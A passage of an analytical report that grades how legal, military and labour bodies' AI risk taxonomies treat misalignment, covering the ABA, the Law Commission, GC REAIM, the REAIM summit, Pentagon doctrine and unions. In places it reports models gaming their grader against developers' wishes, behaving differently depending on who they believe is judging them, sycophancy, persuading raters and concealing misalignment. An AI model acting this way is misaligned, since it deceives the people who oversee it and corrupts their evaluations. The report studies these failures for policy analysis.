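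Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025) reports that false output and data privacy dominate the discussion of problems. The task force considers these manageable because lawyers know about them, unlike unknown problems that may appear later. Its members' examples mostly concern the quality of legal work. Claudia Ray, a partner at a large firm, asks whether junior lawyers will lose their drafting and research skills (deskilling), and whether briefs will cost more to answer because opponents must work harder to separate true claims from false ones. Matthew Braunel, another member, expects AI to improve weak work and dilute strong work. The task force adds that wealthy firms can buy secure tools while others make do with consumer products that put client data at risk.

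The Year 2 report also mentions "agentic" systems, which chain tasks together with growing independence. A discussion of misalignment would fit most naturally here, because an agent that carries out many steps has more room to depart from its instructions. The task force instead writes of "interesting challenges" for the profession and for the teams that support lawyers. The main body of the report is therefore graded "adjacent" because it discusses false output.

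eDiscovery Today's *Year 2 Report on the Impact* (2025) lists two threats in its section on the rule of law, both from people who use AI to deceive. One is disinformation, which Chief Justice John Roberts named in 2024 among four activities that threaten judicial independence. The other is deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, video or sound. Both are misuse, since the system works as its user intends.

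### Deepfakes as evidence

An American court will generally admit a recording if the party offering it brings enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who knows the speaker's voice can be enough. A good voice clone could fool that witness, and the jury would then hear a fake. Conversely, a defendant can claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake, and the other side then has to prove that it is real. LawNext reports that, according to the task force, judges face both problems and are asking whether the existing rules of evidence are adequate.

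The task force's members have not all agreed that the rules need to change. In its first report, from August 2024, the retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist Maura Grossman argued that courts could manage deepfakes under the current rules. ABA Journal's *How is AI affecting courts and law practice?* explains that they opposed a higher standard of proof but supported procedural safeguards that stress validity and reliability. In Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), Joe Stephens, a public defender in Texas, reads the Year 2 report as suggesting that the rules may be insufficient. LawNext presents whether they are sufficient as an open question. Neither source counts the fakes that have reached a jury, so the argument for new rules rests on what the technology can do.

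### Who answers for harm that nobody intended

The task force also leaves open who is liable when a decision made with AI causes harm. It might be the developer, the data supplier, the organisation that deployed the system or the person who relied on it. The task force suggests that courts may settle many of these questions case by case, without comprehensive regulation, and expects more litigation. Stephens considers this approach risky because the old ideas of fault and intent become harder to apply as systems act more independently.

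The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies a gap in some scholars' proposal to hold the people behind an AI agent liable for its conduct, in the way employers are liable for some wrongs their employees commit at work. An employer is liable only if the employee breached a legal duty, and AI agents have no legal duties. If a company takes reasonable care and tells an agent to sell honestly, but the agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have nobody to sue for the fraud. That agent could well be misaligned, and the law would have to deal with it even if lawyers didn't use that word. Lawmakers could create legal duties for AI agents, or courts could treat the agents as if they had them.

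The Law Commission of England and Wales reviews the law and recommends reforms to the government. In July 2025 it published a discussion paper, which has no legal force and makes no proposals, raising concerns about "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and no person is legally responsible. Such gaps could arise because a system may act autonomously and adapt after release, because its workings may be too opaque for anyone to prove what caused the harm, and because many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. The Commission raises the radical possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that a claimant could sue the system itself.

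The Commission comes closer to misalignment than Formal Opinion 512 because it starts from legal doctrine rather than a lawyer's conduct, and its central case is harm that no person chose. But it attributes that harm to autonomy, complexity and opacity, which can produce surprising results even in a system with exactly the right aim, so its grade is "adjacent".

### A warning in the closing pages

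According to LawNext, the final sections of the Year 2 report urge lawyers not to let the short-term work of adopting AI distract them from the consequences of much more powerful systems. Several contributors warn that AI could suddenly reach human-level or superhuman ability while legal institutions are unprepared, and that the results could be catastrophic if governance lags behind the technology. Stephen Wu, an adviser to the task force, sees a role for lawyers in promoting compliance, managing legal risk and, above all, making sure that the rule of law extends to the "development, use, and behavior" of AI systems.

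This goes well beyond the medical associations' warnings, but LawNext's account of it contains no warning about misalignment. The contributors blame slow institutions and do not describe a system acting on an aim that nobody intended. The grade for these pages is "adjacent". Wu comes closest when he mentions the "behavior" of AI systems separately from their use, since this allows for a system that breaks the law without a user wanting it to.

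The warning is the view of its contributors, not ABA policy. The association makes policy through its House of Delegates, and according to a 2024 notice in The SciTech Lawyer, one of its magazines, authors' opinions are not the ABA's unless it adopts them under its bylaws. ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* describes the Year 2 report as resources and practical guidance. The delegates did pass a resolution on AI in February 2023 that asked developers to keep their products under human authority and control and to document important decisions, but it contains no comparable warning about superhuman AI.

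### Using law to specify how AI should behave

Some legal scholars have addressed misalignment directly. In a January 2026 survey, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues propose designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods. They also note that AI systems sometimes conceal their misalignment. The 17 authors come from law, computer science and related fields and speak only for themselves.

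They start from the fact that AI companies mostly write the standards for their own systems, with little public input. Laws in a democracy come from a process that the public can see and change, which gives them a better claim to govern what an AI system does. Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to use law:

- **Its content.** Developers would build a system to obey the rules that would bind a person in its place, even if those rules do not formally apply to software. A system that markets a product would not make fraudulent claims.
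- **Its methods of interpretation.** Where an instruction is unclear, the system could reason from earlier cases, as a judge does, or from established rules for reading statutes.
- **Its concepts.** Law has long experience with people who act on someone else's behalf, and developers could borrow its structures for delegation and trust.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a start-up founder who asks AI agents to research a market, design a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. Without being asked to break the law, one agent may ignore a website's terms of service while collecting data, and another may write forecasts so optimistic that they amount to fraud. Legally aligned agents would do neither. *Law-Following AI* describes the opposite danger in government, where AI agents may follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees would. Such an agent is doing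 what its user intends, so only a separate duty to obey the law would stop it.

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" rather than a complete solution, because much harmful conduct is legal and the law usually takes time to address new kinds of harm. Their argument from legitimacy also applies mainly to democracies, so it gives less reason to make an AI system obey the laws of a dictatorship.

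Developers would then have to decide which law applies. It could be the law of the country where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the people it affects live. Some rules also depend on a state of mind. To prove fraud, a prosecutor usually has to show that the accused meant to deceive, and it is unclear what this would mean for an AI system.

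A clear legal rule also does not ensure that a system will follow it. A model trained to obey the law might learn to avoid only the violations its grader can detect, much as the late version in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues followed its grader rather than its developers. Kolt and colleagues recognise this when they separate choosing standards from the technical problem of making systems comply. Law helps most with choosing standards.

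Kolt raises a further difficulty about much more capable systems. People made existing law for people. AI agents would have to obey it, but they might also sign contracts, bring lawsuits, and help write, interpret and enforce the rules. Developers would then be trying to align these systems with law that the systems were helping to change.

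## Military bodies: reliability, escalation and the chain of command

Medical and legal associations mostly list the duties a professional can breach while using AI. Military planners start with what a system is for, how close it comes to the use of force, and what would follow if it failed. A military list will therefore put software that ranks job applicants far from software that ranks targets, though the two may work in much the same way.

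Classifying AI risks by use helps armed forces focus their scrutiny where a failure would kill people. It also leads them to list mainly unreliable equipment, accidental escalation and questions about which officer is responsible for a decision. Misalignment could occur in almost any use of AI, so it has no obvious place in a list of uses.

### Twelve uses and four criteria

*Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), is among the fullest military risk taxonomies. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission in 2023 at the first of the international REAIM summits. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. Its 17 other members included lawyers, ethicists, specialists in strategy and AI researchers. One was Stuart Russell, author of *Human Compatible*, a book about the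 dangers of machines that pursue badly specified objectives. The report gives the views of the chair and commissioners. It is not binding or the official policy of any state, although ministries from six countries commented on drafts.

The commissioners sort military AI into twelve activities. Seven keep the force running: policy, personnel and legal work, research and testing, procurement, training, logistics, and health. The British defence ministry uses AI to improve the wording of its recruitment material. The other five directly support missions. They include command and control, where NATO uses the Maven Smart System it bought from the American company Palantir, and weapons, such as the automated Sky Sentinel turrets that Ukraine uses to shoot down Russian drones. The commissioners treat national strategy, such as a decision to start or end a war, separately because civilian authorities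 mostly lead it. They found no AI system in regular use at that level.

They then rate each activity on four criteria. The first is military distinctiveness, or how much the activity or its software differs from anything in civilian life. The second is whether the activity is safety-critical, meaning that a failure could kill people, damage infrastructure, harm the environment or make the mission fail. The third is dependence on machine learning, because software that learns from data fails in ways that software with written rules does not. The fourth is how far a fault in one system can spread to others, as when a wrong reading from a surveillance drone passes into a command system and affects a general's orders.

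| Activity | Military distinctiveness | Safety-critical role | Dependence on machine learning | Interaction between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Personnel and legal work | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Research and testing | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Procurement | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Training | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
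| Logistics | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Health and medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Command, control and communications | High | High | High | High |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Moderate to high | High | High | High |
| Vehicles and weapons | High | High | High | High |
| Enhancement of soldiers' abilities | Moderate to high | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Cyber and information operations | High | High | High | High |

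The top priorities are command, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations. The commissioners set these ratings by collective judgement and publish no formula or weights for combining the criteria. The first criterion can count heavily. A failure in health and medicine could easily kill a soldier, but the commissioners lowered that area's priority because military medicine overlaps heavily with civilian medicine.

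Dependence on machine learning is a good criterion for finding systems that might be misaligned, but autonomy is less useful. Since the 1980s, more than 40 states have fielded ship-mounted guns that can detect and destroy incoming missiles by themselves. A gun that follows written rules has only the aims its engineers wrote, whereas a trained system can learn a different aim. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game kept going to the coin's old location after the coin was moved.

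Armed forces increasingly adapt general-purpose models trained by civilian companies. When officials use such a model to draft policy or compare bids, the use scores low on military distinctiveness and gets little attention, even if colleagues use the same model, with the same flaw, to summarise intelligence. The commissioners partly guard against this by asking for some attention to procurement, testing and training, where early mistakes can compound.

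### Flaws that the commissioners find in machine learning

The commissioners' technical chapter uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, which says that an AI system works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective could be one that nobody wrote down, which would be a natural starting point for discussing misalignment, but the commissioners do not take it up. They describe reinforcement learning as learning by exploration and trial and error but leave out the reward, so a reader would not see how training might teach a system to pursue the reward instead of the task.

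They go on to list six common limitations of machine learning:

- false or sycophantic answers;
- unpredictable and emergent outputs, meaning ones that nobody programmed or expected;
- bias hidden in data;
- brittleness, or poor performance on unfamiliar inputs;
- opacity;
- vulnerability to an enemy who tampers with the data or the model.

Sycophancy, the first of these, is the most relevant. The commissioners trace it partly to "limitations in the model's training objectives", which means the fault lies in what developers trained the model to do, not in missing data. Suppose an officer who expects a building to be empty asks a model to confirm it, and the model does so although its own data show people inside. Under the test that Shah and colleagues propose, the model is misaligned, because it had the information and gave the pleasing answer anyway. The commissioners, however, class such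 behaviour as a limit on performance, alongside made-up facts. On its own, this chapter would be graded adjacent.

The word "alignment" also appears in the report with a different meaning. In their foreword, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers warn of a "lack of alignment between training data and the situation on the ground", a mismatch that causes errors.

### Three contexts of risk

The commissioners discuss risks in three contexts: international peace and security, armed conflict, and everything beyond armed conflict. They do not rank the contexts.

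The main danger to peace and security is escalation, in which a crisis grows into a war that neither side wanted. AI might help prevent this by detecting an attack sooner, giving leaders more time to think. It might also speed up military operations so much that leaders have less time and misread each other's signals. Nuclear weapons increase this danger because a government that fears losing its whole arsenal to a rapid, AI-assisted strike has a reason to fire first. If its nuclear command system connects to wider networks, an enemy may also be able to feed it false information.

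Most of this escalation could happen even if every system worked as its designers intended, because it comes from how governments react to each other's machines. Better engineering would therefore prevent only part of it.

On armed conflict, the commissioners consider the warring parties, their soldiers and civilians in turn. They worry most that AI will displace human judgement about whom to attack. This worry applies to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. It also applies to decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend a course of action while a person formally decides.

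The commissioners describe several ways that person's decision can become empty. Automation bias leads a commander to accept a proposed target despite contrary evidence. An early computer estimate of civilian deaths can also anchor the commander, who then gives too little weight to later reports. Over time, deskilling may leave commanders unable to judge without help whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians.

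The commissioners support these worries with legal arguments, experiments and reports from current wars. They point to repeated failures in practice, such as software that classifies civilians as fighters, and say there is little evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. They also write that autonomous weapons have an established "war bias", but the 2024 study they cite, by Rivera and colleagues, tested language models making military and diplomatic decisions in simulations rather than autonomous weapons. If such a model escalates conflicts when nobody wants it to, that might be misalignment, or it might reflect the amount of writing about war in its training data, and the label "bias" doesn't distinguish between the two.

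**Beyond armed conflict.** Governments can also use military AI for policing, border control and counterterrorism, where human rights law applies rather than the law of war. The commissioners list surveillance, discrimination and killings based on weak evidence among the harms. They also cover environmental damage from data centres' energy use and the mining of rare minerals.

### Where the commission names misalignment

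Misalignment appears in the first context, at the end of a passage on how countries may come to depend on other countries and on private companies for AI. The commissioners report concerns that a race for strategic advantage could produce highly capable systems that are "insufficiently 'aligned' with their human principal's values". They add that this could seriously threaten human society. The principal is the person or body the system acts for, so the passage describes a system whose values differ from those of the people it serves, and the report's grade is therefore "named".

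It is the only official or semi-official list discussed so far to get that grade, but the treatment is very short. A box beside the passage covers AGI and existential risk. The commissioners call scenarios in which machines escape human control "speculative", then discuss how talk of AGI is itself affecting stability between states. They do not attribute passages to individual members, so readers cannot tell from the report whether Russell was responsible for this one.

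The chapter opens with a rule about evidence that helps explain the brevity. The commissioners write that claims about risk cannot rest on what systems could "potentially do". The rule sensibly guards against panic and salesmanship, but the commissioners apply it unevenly. They discuss whether AI "could potentially" help someone build biological or chemical weapons, while conceding that current systems may offer little more than an internet search. Evidence of misalignment can also meet the rule's standard. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues, published ten months after the commission's report, measured a model following a grader against its developers' wishes.

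None of the five core recommendations deals with misalignment, but several of the detailed ones would help against it. The commissioners want developers to accept an obligation to shut systems down, armed forces to retest systems that keep learning, and operators to report anomalous behaviour.

One instruction could misdirect an investigation. If a system produces an unexpected output, armed forces should "investigate whether the system was used in line with doctrine" and reassess whether to deploy it. The investigation therefore starts with the user's conduct. If the user followed every rule, the investigator can still reconsider deployment, but neither step includes asking what goal the system was pursuing.

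### Why the chain of command matters

Military law already has rules for an agent that departs from its orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine assumes that subordinates may have intentions that differ from the commander's, so it could easily extend to a misaligned machine.

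The commissioners reject that step. They argue that command responsibility rests on a relationship between people and that armed forces must not apply it to machines. They fear that officers will start to treat machines as able to take the blame. A state remains responsible for what its forces do with AI, and an operator can still commit a war crime with it. But prosecutors must prove the operator's state of mind, which raises the same difficulty the Law Commission of England and Wales found in its study of liability gaps. An operator who sincerely intended a lawful attack may have committed no crime if the system pursued another aim.

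The commission's position protects accountability, but it makes officers less likely to consider that a machine might disobey. Commanders expect to check a new recruit's motives as well as competence, but with equipment they look for faults. In principle, an army could hold only people responsible and still watch its machines for unintended aims.

### The Pathways to Action

Governments met for the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, has 28 short paragraphs and no legal force. Unlike the commission's report, it was endorsed by governments. It opens with a call for a better shared understanding of risks, "including miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation".

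The document does not define "loss of control". The military meaning, that people no longer decide on the use of force, fits the context better than the AI safety one. The phrase is listed between miscalculation and escalation, which are things that happen to leaders in a crisis. The organisers also used "control" in the military sense. *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), a press release Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued on the summit's last day, stresses human responsibility and control in "critical decisions such as the use of force". Even in the AI safety sense, the phrase would describe an outcome but not whether a system's aims had caused it.

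A later paragraph recommends risk assessments before deployment and mentions "unanticipated, emergent behaviours". This could include misalignment, since an aim that a system picks up in training is unanticipated, but it could equally include a harmless new ability. The document is awkward to grade because it gives no cause for these behaviours, and "adjacent" normally requires a symptom with an alternative explanation. Adjacent is still the closest grade, since the states describe odd behaviour but no aim.

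The most unusual clause concerns assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system is reliable and secure. The states say it is critical to anticipate "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods", including AGI or even artificial superintelligence. Testers can only vouch for behaviour they know how to test, so a pass is weaker evidence if the system has become much more capable since they designed the tests. A misaligned system that recognised a test and behaved well during it would undermine assurance even more seriously, but the clause covers only capability, and its grade is also adjacent.

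Governments endorsed this clause, whereas the American Bar Association's warning about superhuman AI was the view of contributors. The governments also agreed to support research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Such research might one day reveal a model's aims directly, although the document recommends it for security and reliability. Most of the other recommendations are about people. The document calls for trained operators and clear chains of command, and says decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement.

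### How many states endorsed it

Counts of the endorsements differ because states kept joining. Particle News' *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit*, a news aggregator's summary, gives 35 of the 85 participating countries. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) gives 39, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, gives 40 as of 26 February. The later list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), dated only "as of today", has 45 names.

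All of these figures are below those for the earlier summits. According to GC REAIM, 58 states endorsed the Call to Action from The Hague in 2023 and 63 endorsed the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024. China and the United States both supported the first document, but of the two only the United States supported the second. China, the United States, Russia and Israel did not endorse the third. Some of the countries most able to build advanced military AI have therefore not accepted even a non-binding sentence about superintelligence.

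Just Security notes that no government has officially explained its decision, and suspects that more specific commitments deterred some of them. RSIS points to worsening relations between China and the United States and between the United States and Europe, and to a delay in holding the summit. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent United Nations discussions as a new forum for international norms on military AI. RSIS doubts that this alternative venue explains the lost support, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both the summits and the UN resolutions.

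The states also dropped three of the commission's five core recommendations: a permanent dialogue, a network of experts, and a legally binding agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GC REAIM, France, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all accepted the principle of human control in some form. They have been less willing to let others bind them to it. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk, according to RSIS.

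### The objection that this is hype

Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, published a sharp criticism of the mood at the summit. The piece argued that engineers, buyers and managers make decisions at every stage of a technology's development, but marketing hides this work and presents AI as an independent intelligence that is maturing rapidly. Governments then fear falling behind and shorten the slow procurement checks that would have revealed whether a system was fit for use.

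The criticism targets claims about what AI can do and hurried purchases. It does not cover the clause on AGI and superintelligence, and it includes praise for the outcome document as pragmatic. Its reasoning would still apply to that clause, because a warning about superintelligence could add to the danger if it makes an armed force feel that it must buy quickly.

The argument is persuasive on procurement. The essay cites Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza, which Just Security says have helped its forces find and attack targets faster, with very high civilian casualties. Commanders chose how to use the systems and how much checking to do, so the harm can be explained without assuming an intelligent machine with its own aims.

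The argument is weaker as a reason to ignore misalignment. Its claim that AI has yet to deliver on its promises has lost force as systems have improved since February 2026. More importantly, misalignment can arise even when people direct a technology's development. People made every decision in the training of the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied, and the model's deference to its grader still grew. Careful procurement would help with this as well, because a buyer with time to test a system thoroughly is more likely to discover that its behavior changes with who it believes is judging it.

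### American doctrine

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. Its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable systems must be built to fulfil their intended functions, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to let people disengage or deactivate them if they show unintended behaviour. The principles are official policy, not law.

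The "Governable" principle is unusually relevant to misalignment because an off switch works regardless of why a system has gone wrong. But an operator has to notice the problem first, and might see no reason to switch off a system that pursues a grader's approval, since such a system can look well behaved. The principle is graded "adjacent" because it mentions unintended behaviour but not unintended aims.

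Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is more specific and binds the department's staff. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, for which the International Committee of the Red Cross wants new international rules. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander set should break off the attack or request further instructions from an operator.

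The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that the operators did not intend to hit. It lists causes of failure such as human error, software coding errors, enemy interference and unexpected battlefield situations. The list is open-ended, so the rules would still cover a misaligned weapon, but the list would not prompt a reader to look for one. The directive's grade is "adjacent".

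It is harder to tell whether both documents still apply in late 2026. The department published a new AI strategy in January, which Just Security describes as a plan to make the armed forces more "lethal and efficient" through rapid adoption, with faster procurement and less regulation. Just Security does not mention a repeal of either document, and a Pentagon directive normally remains in force until the department cancels or replaces it, so Directive 3000.09 probably remained in force after the strategy was published. The 2020 principles are more vulnerable, because officials can stop applying a statement of values without withdrawing it.

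### When the supplier is the risk

The Pentagon has also designated an AI company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, where the government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

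The government's argument resembles a worry about misalignment, because in both cases a system given a commander's instruction may act on someone else's wishes or some other aim. But the government attributes the danger to the people who run the company. A model that kept to its maker's limits against a commander's orders would be doing what its maker intended, even if not what its user intended.

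Governments and AI suppliers both have serious arguments about who should set the limits. Armed forces cannot safely plan an operation around software that a company might alter, and a government, unlike a company, answers to voters. But a supplier that openly asks for conditions before a sale is not secretly tampering with its product, and a model that carries out every order would also carry out an order to spy on citizens unlawfully.

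Changing supplier would resolve the government's concern about the current supplier's influence, but the replacement model could have acquired unintended aims in its own training. The government would then need someone who could find and correct those aims, which for most commercial models is still the company that trained them. Correcting a model requires the same ability to influence it that the government called a risk.

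## Labor bodies: job loss, surveillance and bargaining power

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about who should control a model. Unions ask a similar question about AI in the workplace. Doctors, lawyers and officers mostly operate AI themselves, but many union members work under software their employer chose. Most of the harms unions list therefore start with a management decision, and software may do the most damage when it does exactly what managers want.

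### The AFL-CIO's eight priorities

The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a four-page list of principles, on 15 October. Its 65 member unions represent nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). The principles are official policy but not binding. In its press release, the AFL-CIO offered them as a blueprint for employers and legislators.

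| Priority | Harm behind it | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor rights and bargaining | Job losses without notice; surveillance and scheduling that punish union organisers | Employers |
| Limits on harmful uses at work | Hidden monitoring, an unsafe pace, stress, injury, deskilling, sale of workers' data | Employers and public agencies |
| Copyright | Use of creative work, voices and likenesses without consent or pay | "Generative AI" in the wording, developers in the remedy |
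| Training | Displaced workers get poor courses or no help | Nobody in particular, apart from sellers of quick fixes |
| Workers' voice in research | Botched tools that do not suit the job | Developers and organisations that ignore workers |
| Transparency and accountability | Secret or mistaken decisions about hiring, discipline and dismissal | Employers and AI companies |
| Government purchasing | Unsafe systems, worse services, harm to public employees | Public agencies |
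| Civil rights and democracy | Discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes | People and organisations that use AI this way |

Employers, public agencies or developers are responsible in six of the eight rows. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, gave the reason in an April 2026 speech, reported in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. She called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", but described the labor movement as "anti-greed" rather than anti-technology.

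In its principles, the federation asks for "AI systems that harm workers and the public" to be liable, but it probably means AI companies and employers. The sentence before refers to both, and the federation wants large financial penalties, which software cannot pay. Read literally, the wording resembles the Law Commission's radical idea of letting a claimant sue an AI system.

The federation lists bargaining first and also wants unions to have a role in training, publicly funded research and government purchasing. It has an interest in some of these remedies because unions run many of the training centres it recommends. The harms may still be real, but the federation offers little evidence of their size. It calls them "well-documented" without citing any sources, and refers to a high error rate in AI systems without giving a figure.

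Under the principles, if AI displaces workers, employers owe them notice, income support and retraining. The federation was blunter at the launch, warning of the mass job losses that many leaders in AI have predicted, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025).

### Why opacity matters to unions

Under the sixth priority, the AFL-CIO says that AI is often a "black box", meaning that workers don't know when or how their employer uses it. If an employer secretly uses an algorithm to decide whom to promote or dismiss, workers cannot tell whether the decision broke a civil rights law or a collective agreement, and so have no basis for a complaint.

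AI safety researchers use the same phrase for a different problem: a model whose internal workings even its developer cannot interpret. An employer could tell every worker about its scheduling software, explain each decision in simple language, and still not know what the software had learned to pursue. The federation's remedies, such as explanations, appeals and human review, would more reliably expose a secretive employer than detect a misaligned system.

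### "Dangerous directives"

Two passages in the principles come closest to describing misalignment. Under the second priority, the federation wants AI systems tested before and during use to guard against "dangerous directives that harm workers and the public". It does not define a dangerous directive, but the surrounding text is about software that pushes people to work faster in unsafe ways, so the term probably means an instruction that software gives to a worker. The sixth priority would give workers the right to override AI decisions without retaliation, "especially in safety-sensitive or even life-or-death situations".

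Both passages allow for a system that gives a harmful instruction nobody wanted. But the federation does not describe an aim behind the instruction, and elsewhere it attributes failed tools to "clumsy development and deployment that ignores workers", so the grade is adjacent.

Like the Pentagon's off switch, a worker's right to override an instruction would help whatever made the instruction dangerous, but only if the worker recognises the danger. This is harder when the harm is gradual or affects someone the worker never meets.

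A warehouse that wants fewer injuries might train its scheduling software to reduce the number of injury reports. The software could then learn to give fewer shifts to people who report injuries. A union would call this retaliation and hold the employer responsible, which seems right because the employer chose the software and its target. But the managers never wanted to punish anyone, so an investigation that looked only for a vindictive manager would find none and might leave the target unchanged.

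This case is even harder to describe under *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution before the August 2026 convention of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), which represents public employees. The resolution defines AI as a system that uses "objectives defined by humans", which excludes aims that nobody set. The OECD definition that the military commissioners used allows for implicit objectives. The AFSCME resolution focuses on officials, who it claims use the availability of AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

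### How the International Labour Organization estimates exposure

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency run jointly by governments, employers and workers' organisations, has better numbers than the unions, but on a narrower question. The ILO's May 2025 release, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, reports that a quarter of jobs worldwide are potentially exposed to generative AI, and that AI is more likely to transform these jobs than replace them.

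The estimate comes from a study with Poland's National Research Institute, *Generative AI and jobs*. The researchers took a representative sample of tasks from the 29,753 in Poland's official classification of occupations. They asked 1,640 working people from all the main occupational groups how far AI could automate those tasks. This produced 52,558 judgements on 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task. A smaller group of international experts also gave their views and discussed them over several rounds.

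The researchers also asked several generative AI tools to extend the survey's findings and to balance the views of experts against those of people who do the work, according to *ILO Working Paper*, a summary by a staff union at the European University Institute.

Exposure to generative AI varies widely by occupation and country. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) places only 3.3% of workers in the most exposed category and finds that clerical workers and women are more exposed than others. Aix-Marseille Université's *Generative AI and Jobs* reports that 34% of employment is exposed in rich countries and 11% in low-income ones. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a newer ILO working paper, examines how unequal access to digital technology and differences in people's tasks make the effects differ between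 countries.

These figures measure what people think AI could do, not what employers will do with it. With a quarter of jobs exposed, dismissals could be few or many, depending on whether employers keep their staff and change the work. Unions worry most about that decision, so the index neither supports nor refutes their forecasts of job loss. The ratings may also be too low by now, because they were based on tools available in 2025 or earlier, and AI has since become much more capable.

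The ILO also covers physical and mental harm in its 2025 report on health and safety at work. It welcomes robots that take over dangerous tasks, but warns that software-driven workloads can cause stress and that relying too much on automation can weaken human oversight. Misalignment would fit more naturally in a safety report like this than in the exposure index, which measures whether AI could do a task, not how it would behave while doing it.

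### Europe's unions and Hollywood's performers

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) lists more AI risks than the AFL-CIO does. Its resolution *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, adopted by its executive committee in March 2025, is official policy but not binding. It covers lost jobs, lower wages, discrimination, surveillance, copyright, energy and water use, and the dominance of a few American and Chinese companies. According to the resolution, AI is neither good nor bad for workers, and its effect depends partly on "by whom it is being controlled". This is control in the labor sense, which concerns which people control AI.

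The ETUC also lists two harms to workers that the AFL-CIO does not mention. One is that a worker who operates an AI system could be blamed for the damage it does, instead of the company that developed or installed it. The other is the low pay and heavy monitoring of people who label training data and moderate content, often in poorer countries.

The ETUC treats data labelling as a matter of exploitation, but labellers' working conditions may also affect how AI behaves. Developers use people's ratings to show a model what they want, and in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models learned to persuade their raters. Raters who have to rush are presumably easier to persuade, so better conditions might also reduce misalignment, though the ETUC does not argue this.

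The resolution's figures are mostly about energy and internet connections, and none are about jobs. It claims that training large models can use as much electricity as entire countries, and that a single model can cause as much carbon pollution as five cars over their lifetimes. These claims are hard to reconcile, because generating even a small country's electricity would normally cause far more pollution than five cars. For harm at work, European unions rely on reports from members. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, describes reports of automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and more intense work, but does not count them.

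The ETUC's grade is "adjacent," based on one sentence about systems that handle sensitive interactions poorly because they lack empathy and an understanding of context.

Performers worry more specifically that a studio will use their face or voice without them. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for film and television performers, has put its categories into a contract that binds the studios that signed it. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines a digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. For leading and supporting actors, it separates replicas made in connection with a job, for instance by scanning the actor on set, from those made independently.

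The 2026 agreement adds rules on "synthetic performers", characters that generative AI creates without copying any particular person. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers state they do not intend to put one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value". The two sides did not define this phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, but a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned. Members approved the agreement with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

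These contract terms are graded absent. The danger for an actor is a synthetic performer that does exactly what the studio wants, and perfectly aligning the system would not reduce that danger.

### Harms that AI developers seldom list

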